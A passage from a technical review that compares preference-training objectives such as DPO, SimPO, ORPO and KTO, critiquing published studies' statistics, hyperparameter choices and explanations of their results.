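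### Prompt-specific bias as an explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that training with pointwise objectives wastes effort on differences in prompt-specific bias, their term for the average score of a prompt's answers. Suppose a model scores the preferred and rejected answers to one prompt at 4 and 3, and those to another at −3 and −4. Both pairs are in the right order with a margin of 1, so a pairwise loss is the same for both. A pointwise loss with its boundary at zero also has to push the rejected answer's 3 below zero and the preferred answer's −3 above it.

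The gradients show the difference. Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and add a small amount to both. The rate at which the loss changes is

$$\underbrace{f'(r_w - r_l) - f'(r_w - r_l) = 0}_{\text{any pairwise loss } f} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\sigma(r_w) - 1 + \sigma(r_l)}_{\text{ASFT}}$$

For the example pair, ASFT's expression is 0.12 − 1 + 0.29 = −0.59, so the loss would fall if both scores rose by the same amount. DPO's loss would not change, which on this account is an advantage because the model can use its capacity on pairs it still ranks wrongly.

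The account predicts a gap only for tasks of intermediate difficulty. On an easy task the model has enough capacity to both remove the bias and rank the pairs, and on a very hard one it can do neither well. The test of this prediction used small neural networks that scored two numerical responses to a numerical prompt. In half the prompts, both responses got an extra 0.9. Without this bias, all the objectives ranked equally well. With it, pairwise losses ranked clearly better at three hidden units, but not at one or at more than four. The pointwise networks also removed more of the bias from their scores.

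This shows that the mechanism can work, but the task almost guarantees that it will. The better response always had the higher number, so a network could rank every pair correctly by using that number as its score. The pointwise losses also required the network to learn which prompts had the bonus.

The evidence from language models is weaker. The trained 8-billion-parameter models had more prompt-specific bias after pairwise training than after pointwise training, as predicted, but the results for the smaller model were mixed. Nobody varied the amount of bias in real preference data to see whether the gap between pairwise and pointwise training changed with it. The explanation based on intermediate difficulty is also hard to falsify, because a task's difficulty was judged partly from the results it was meant to explain. The finding that pairwise losses did better in these experiments is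 therefore much better supported than the explanation for it.

### Twenty variants with shared settings

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 other objectives on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The training pairs came from the model's own answers to school mathematics problems, and the test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 problems of the same kind. Each objective had five runs. Correcting for 19 comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026 (0.05/19). The table shows selected results.

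| Objective | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2% | 1.6 | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.4% | 1.6 | +1.7 | 0.22 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| Hinge loss | 49.9% | 2.4 | +0.1 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | Below 0.0001 |

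No objective was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss function makes a difference of about one point and that developers can safely use plain DPO.

The paper gives the detectable difference as 1 point, which is far too optimistic. With five runs per objective at the corrected threshold, if two objectives vary as much as DPO did, the true difference has to be about 7 or 8 points for an 80% chance of detecting it. ORPO's lead has an interval of roughly −2 to +10 points at the corrected level, so the result is compatible with no advantage and with a very large one.

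To show that two objectives perform practically equally, a researcher has to decide in advance how large a difference is negligible, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. If the limit is one point and accuracy varies between runs as much as DPO's did, this takes about 90 runs per objective.

What varied between the runs is also unclear. Li found a bug that had fed the data to the model in the same order whatever the seed, and reports that 12 of the 20 objectives ended with identical losses in all five runs. Identical models should give identical answers, yet every objective has a spread of at least 0.6 points. When Li fixed the bug and retrained DPO with three seeds, its standard deviation fell from 2.3 to 0.6. With a spread that small, ORPO's lead would easily have passed the corrected threshold.

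Plain SFT scored 54.4% in the corrected runs, higher than any of the 20 preference objectives. ORPO and CPO both contain an SFT term, which may explain some of their lead over DPO. The evidence for this is indirect, because SFT used the dataset's gold solutions, while the preference pairs came from the model's own answers.

### Why SimPO came last and then first

Among the 7-billion-parameter models in Li's study, SimPO had the highest accuracy at 85.8%, followed by DPO at 83.9%, IPO at 81.4%, KTO at 80.2% and SFT at 76.4%. Li attributes the reversal to model size. But these scores count only answers in the expected format. Under a more flexible answer-extraction rule, DPO led with 85.0% and SimPO dropped to 81.0%, fourth of the five. That rule usually takes the last number in the output, so the SimPO model may have kept writing after answering.

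Li also trained the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, but trained all the parameters of the smaller models in the main comparison. Li tried both methods at 3 billion parameters and found little difference, but SimPO scored exactly 6.90% with each, which would be a surprising coincidence for two separately trained models. Li did not run full training at 7 billion parameters.

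SimPO's failure on the smallest model probably has more to do with its settings. According to the paper, each variant used its published defaults, but the settings listed for SimPO include the same learning rate (0.000001) and $\beta$ (0.1) as DPO, and SimPO's usual $\beta$ is about 2. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the target margin $\gamma/\beta$ is 5 per token. At that margin, a typical chosen token would be about 150 times as probable as a typical rejected one, so the loss keeps pushing at close to full strength throughout training.

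*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) had already reported that SimPO's performance collapses when $\beta$ is 0.1 and training runs for three epochs. Li used both values. AlphaPO, which like SimPO averages over tokens, came second to last.

The mathematics runs by Gorbatovski and colleagues also used Qwen2.5 models, which makes the mismatch clearer. At 7 billion parameters, the best $\beta$ was 0.1 for DPO and 20 for SimPO, so a shared value of 0.1 suits DPO but is 200 times too small for SimPO. A small $\beta$ doesn't always harm methods that use a per-token score, since ORPO's best value on the same data was 0.001, though with a lower learning rate than Li's and one epoch of training.

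The next table compares SimPO with DPO across three studies. The differences are in percentage points, on each study's own measure.

| Study and task | SimPO's $\beta$ | Target margin $\gamma/\beta$ | SimPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, chat, 8B | 1, tuned | 0.5 | +0.8 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, mathematics, 7B | 20, tuned | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, mathematics, 14B | 20, tuned | 0.05 | −1.3 |
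| Geng and colleagues, 11 benchmarks, 8B | Best of four settings | 0.3 to 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Li, mathematics, 1.5B | 0.1 | 5 | −11.5 |
| Li, mathematics, 7B, strict format | 0.1 | 5 | +2.0 |
| Li, mathematics, 7B, flexible format | 0.1 | 5 | −4.0 |

When researchers tuned SimPO, its average score was within about a point of DPO's. Differences on individual benchmarks can be larger. In the comparison by Geng and colleagues, SimPO was 7.7 points behind DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly ahead on programming.

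Li's finding that objectives differ less on other tasks also needs careful interpretation. Five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another on MATH, a set of harder problems, and within 0.47 points on three general tests. But on the general tests, the trained models were within 0.3 points of the untrained one. A test can't show which objective is better if training on school mathematics barely changes a model's score on it.

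### Other broad comparisons

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 methods, most of which sample new responses during training, on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each method was tuned over three hyperparameters, with three values for each, and the project took more than 3,500 runs. The table gives some of the win rates against the SFT model, as scored by a 7-billion-parameter judge.

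| Objective | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| GPO | 64% | 49% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

With 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that the judge is right only 70% of the time. DPO's 18-point lead over IPO on dialogue is still too large to be chance. But their DPO collected new preferences during training, so these results are a poor guide to the fixed-data method that the other studies tested. Their $\beta$ must also mean something different, because its best value on summaries was 0, where the standard DPO loss has no gradient.

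The remaining comparisons tested fewer objectives. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) found that DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO scored almost the same at their best settings. The two length-normalised methods had better average scores across all the settings searched, so they may be easier to tune. *AdaDPO* (2026) proposes a way of balancing DPO's gradient updates and reports the best of 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ for each method. AdaDPO had the best score on AlpacaEval 2, but DPO was 1.4 points ahead on Arena-Hard, with overlapping margins of error, and the two were level on MT-Bench.

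These studies offer some support for the view that pairwise objectives perform better. In Li's 1.5-billion-parameter runs, KTO and Cal-DPO did at least as well as DPO, which fits the finding that the gap is small on small models. At 7 billion parameters, KTO scored below both DPO and IPO, though only about a point below IPO.

ORPO's original loss did badly in the UltraFeedback experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues but ranked first of 20 variants in Li's study. The difference may be due to how useful imitation was in each. SFT was the best fixed-data method on Li's mathematics problems, but it scored far below every preference-trained model in the UltraFeedback experiment. An SFT term in the loss would help in Li's setting and hurt in the UltraFeedback one. Li's models had also been instruction-tuned before ORPO began, so neither result measures how well ORPO replaces a missing SFT stage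 on mathematics.

### What open projects chose

*Tulu 3* (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO on UltraFeedback, starting from an early SFT checkpoint. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the checkpoint overall, so the developers tuned it further and used it for their final models. This was a sensible way to choose a method, but the other two methods did not get the same extra tuning.

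Later projects on the same family of open models kept DPO. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3*, DPO raised the score on a programming benchmark from 75.8% to 81.9% but lowered the IFEval score from 83.9% to 80.6%. These results support including a preference stage, but they don't compare DPO with SimPO, ORPO or KTO.

Other papers have also reused these settings. *WildTrace* (2026) repeats the DPO stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with $\beta$ at 5, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses length-normalised DPO with the same $\beta$ on the preference data of the older OLMo 2. For two responses of 200 tokens each, a $\beta$ of 5 on per-token average log-probabilities has the same effect as 0.025 on summed log-probabilities. That is well below DPO's usual 0.1, as were the best values that Gorbatovski and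 colleagues found for ordinary DPO in chat (0.003 to 0.01). Many published DPO baselines may therefore have used too large a $\beta$.

DPO settings that work in one project may fail in another. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) trained models of several sizes with DPO on a dense grid of settings. Low validation loss was only weakly related to high benchmark scores, and Mahadik concludes that developers need to tune DPO for each model, dataset and evaluation.

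### Matched tuning and wrong labels

None of these comparisons deliberately flipped labels or varied the share of wrong ones. The chat results of Gorbatovski and colleagues apply to data with some doubtful labels, since they used UltraFeedback, where *When Data is the Algorithm* found many. But the results don't show whether more such labels would change the ranking.

APO-Zero might lose less performance than DPO as the share of mislabelled examples rises, because it has the same fading gradient that is meant to protect KTO from such examples. The flipped-label experiments with SymPO, PACMR-DPO and PLC-DPO can't settle this, because they used shared or published settings instead of tuning each method at each noise level.
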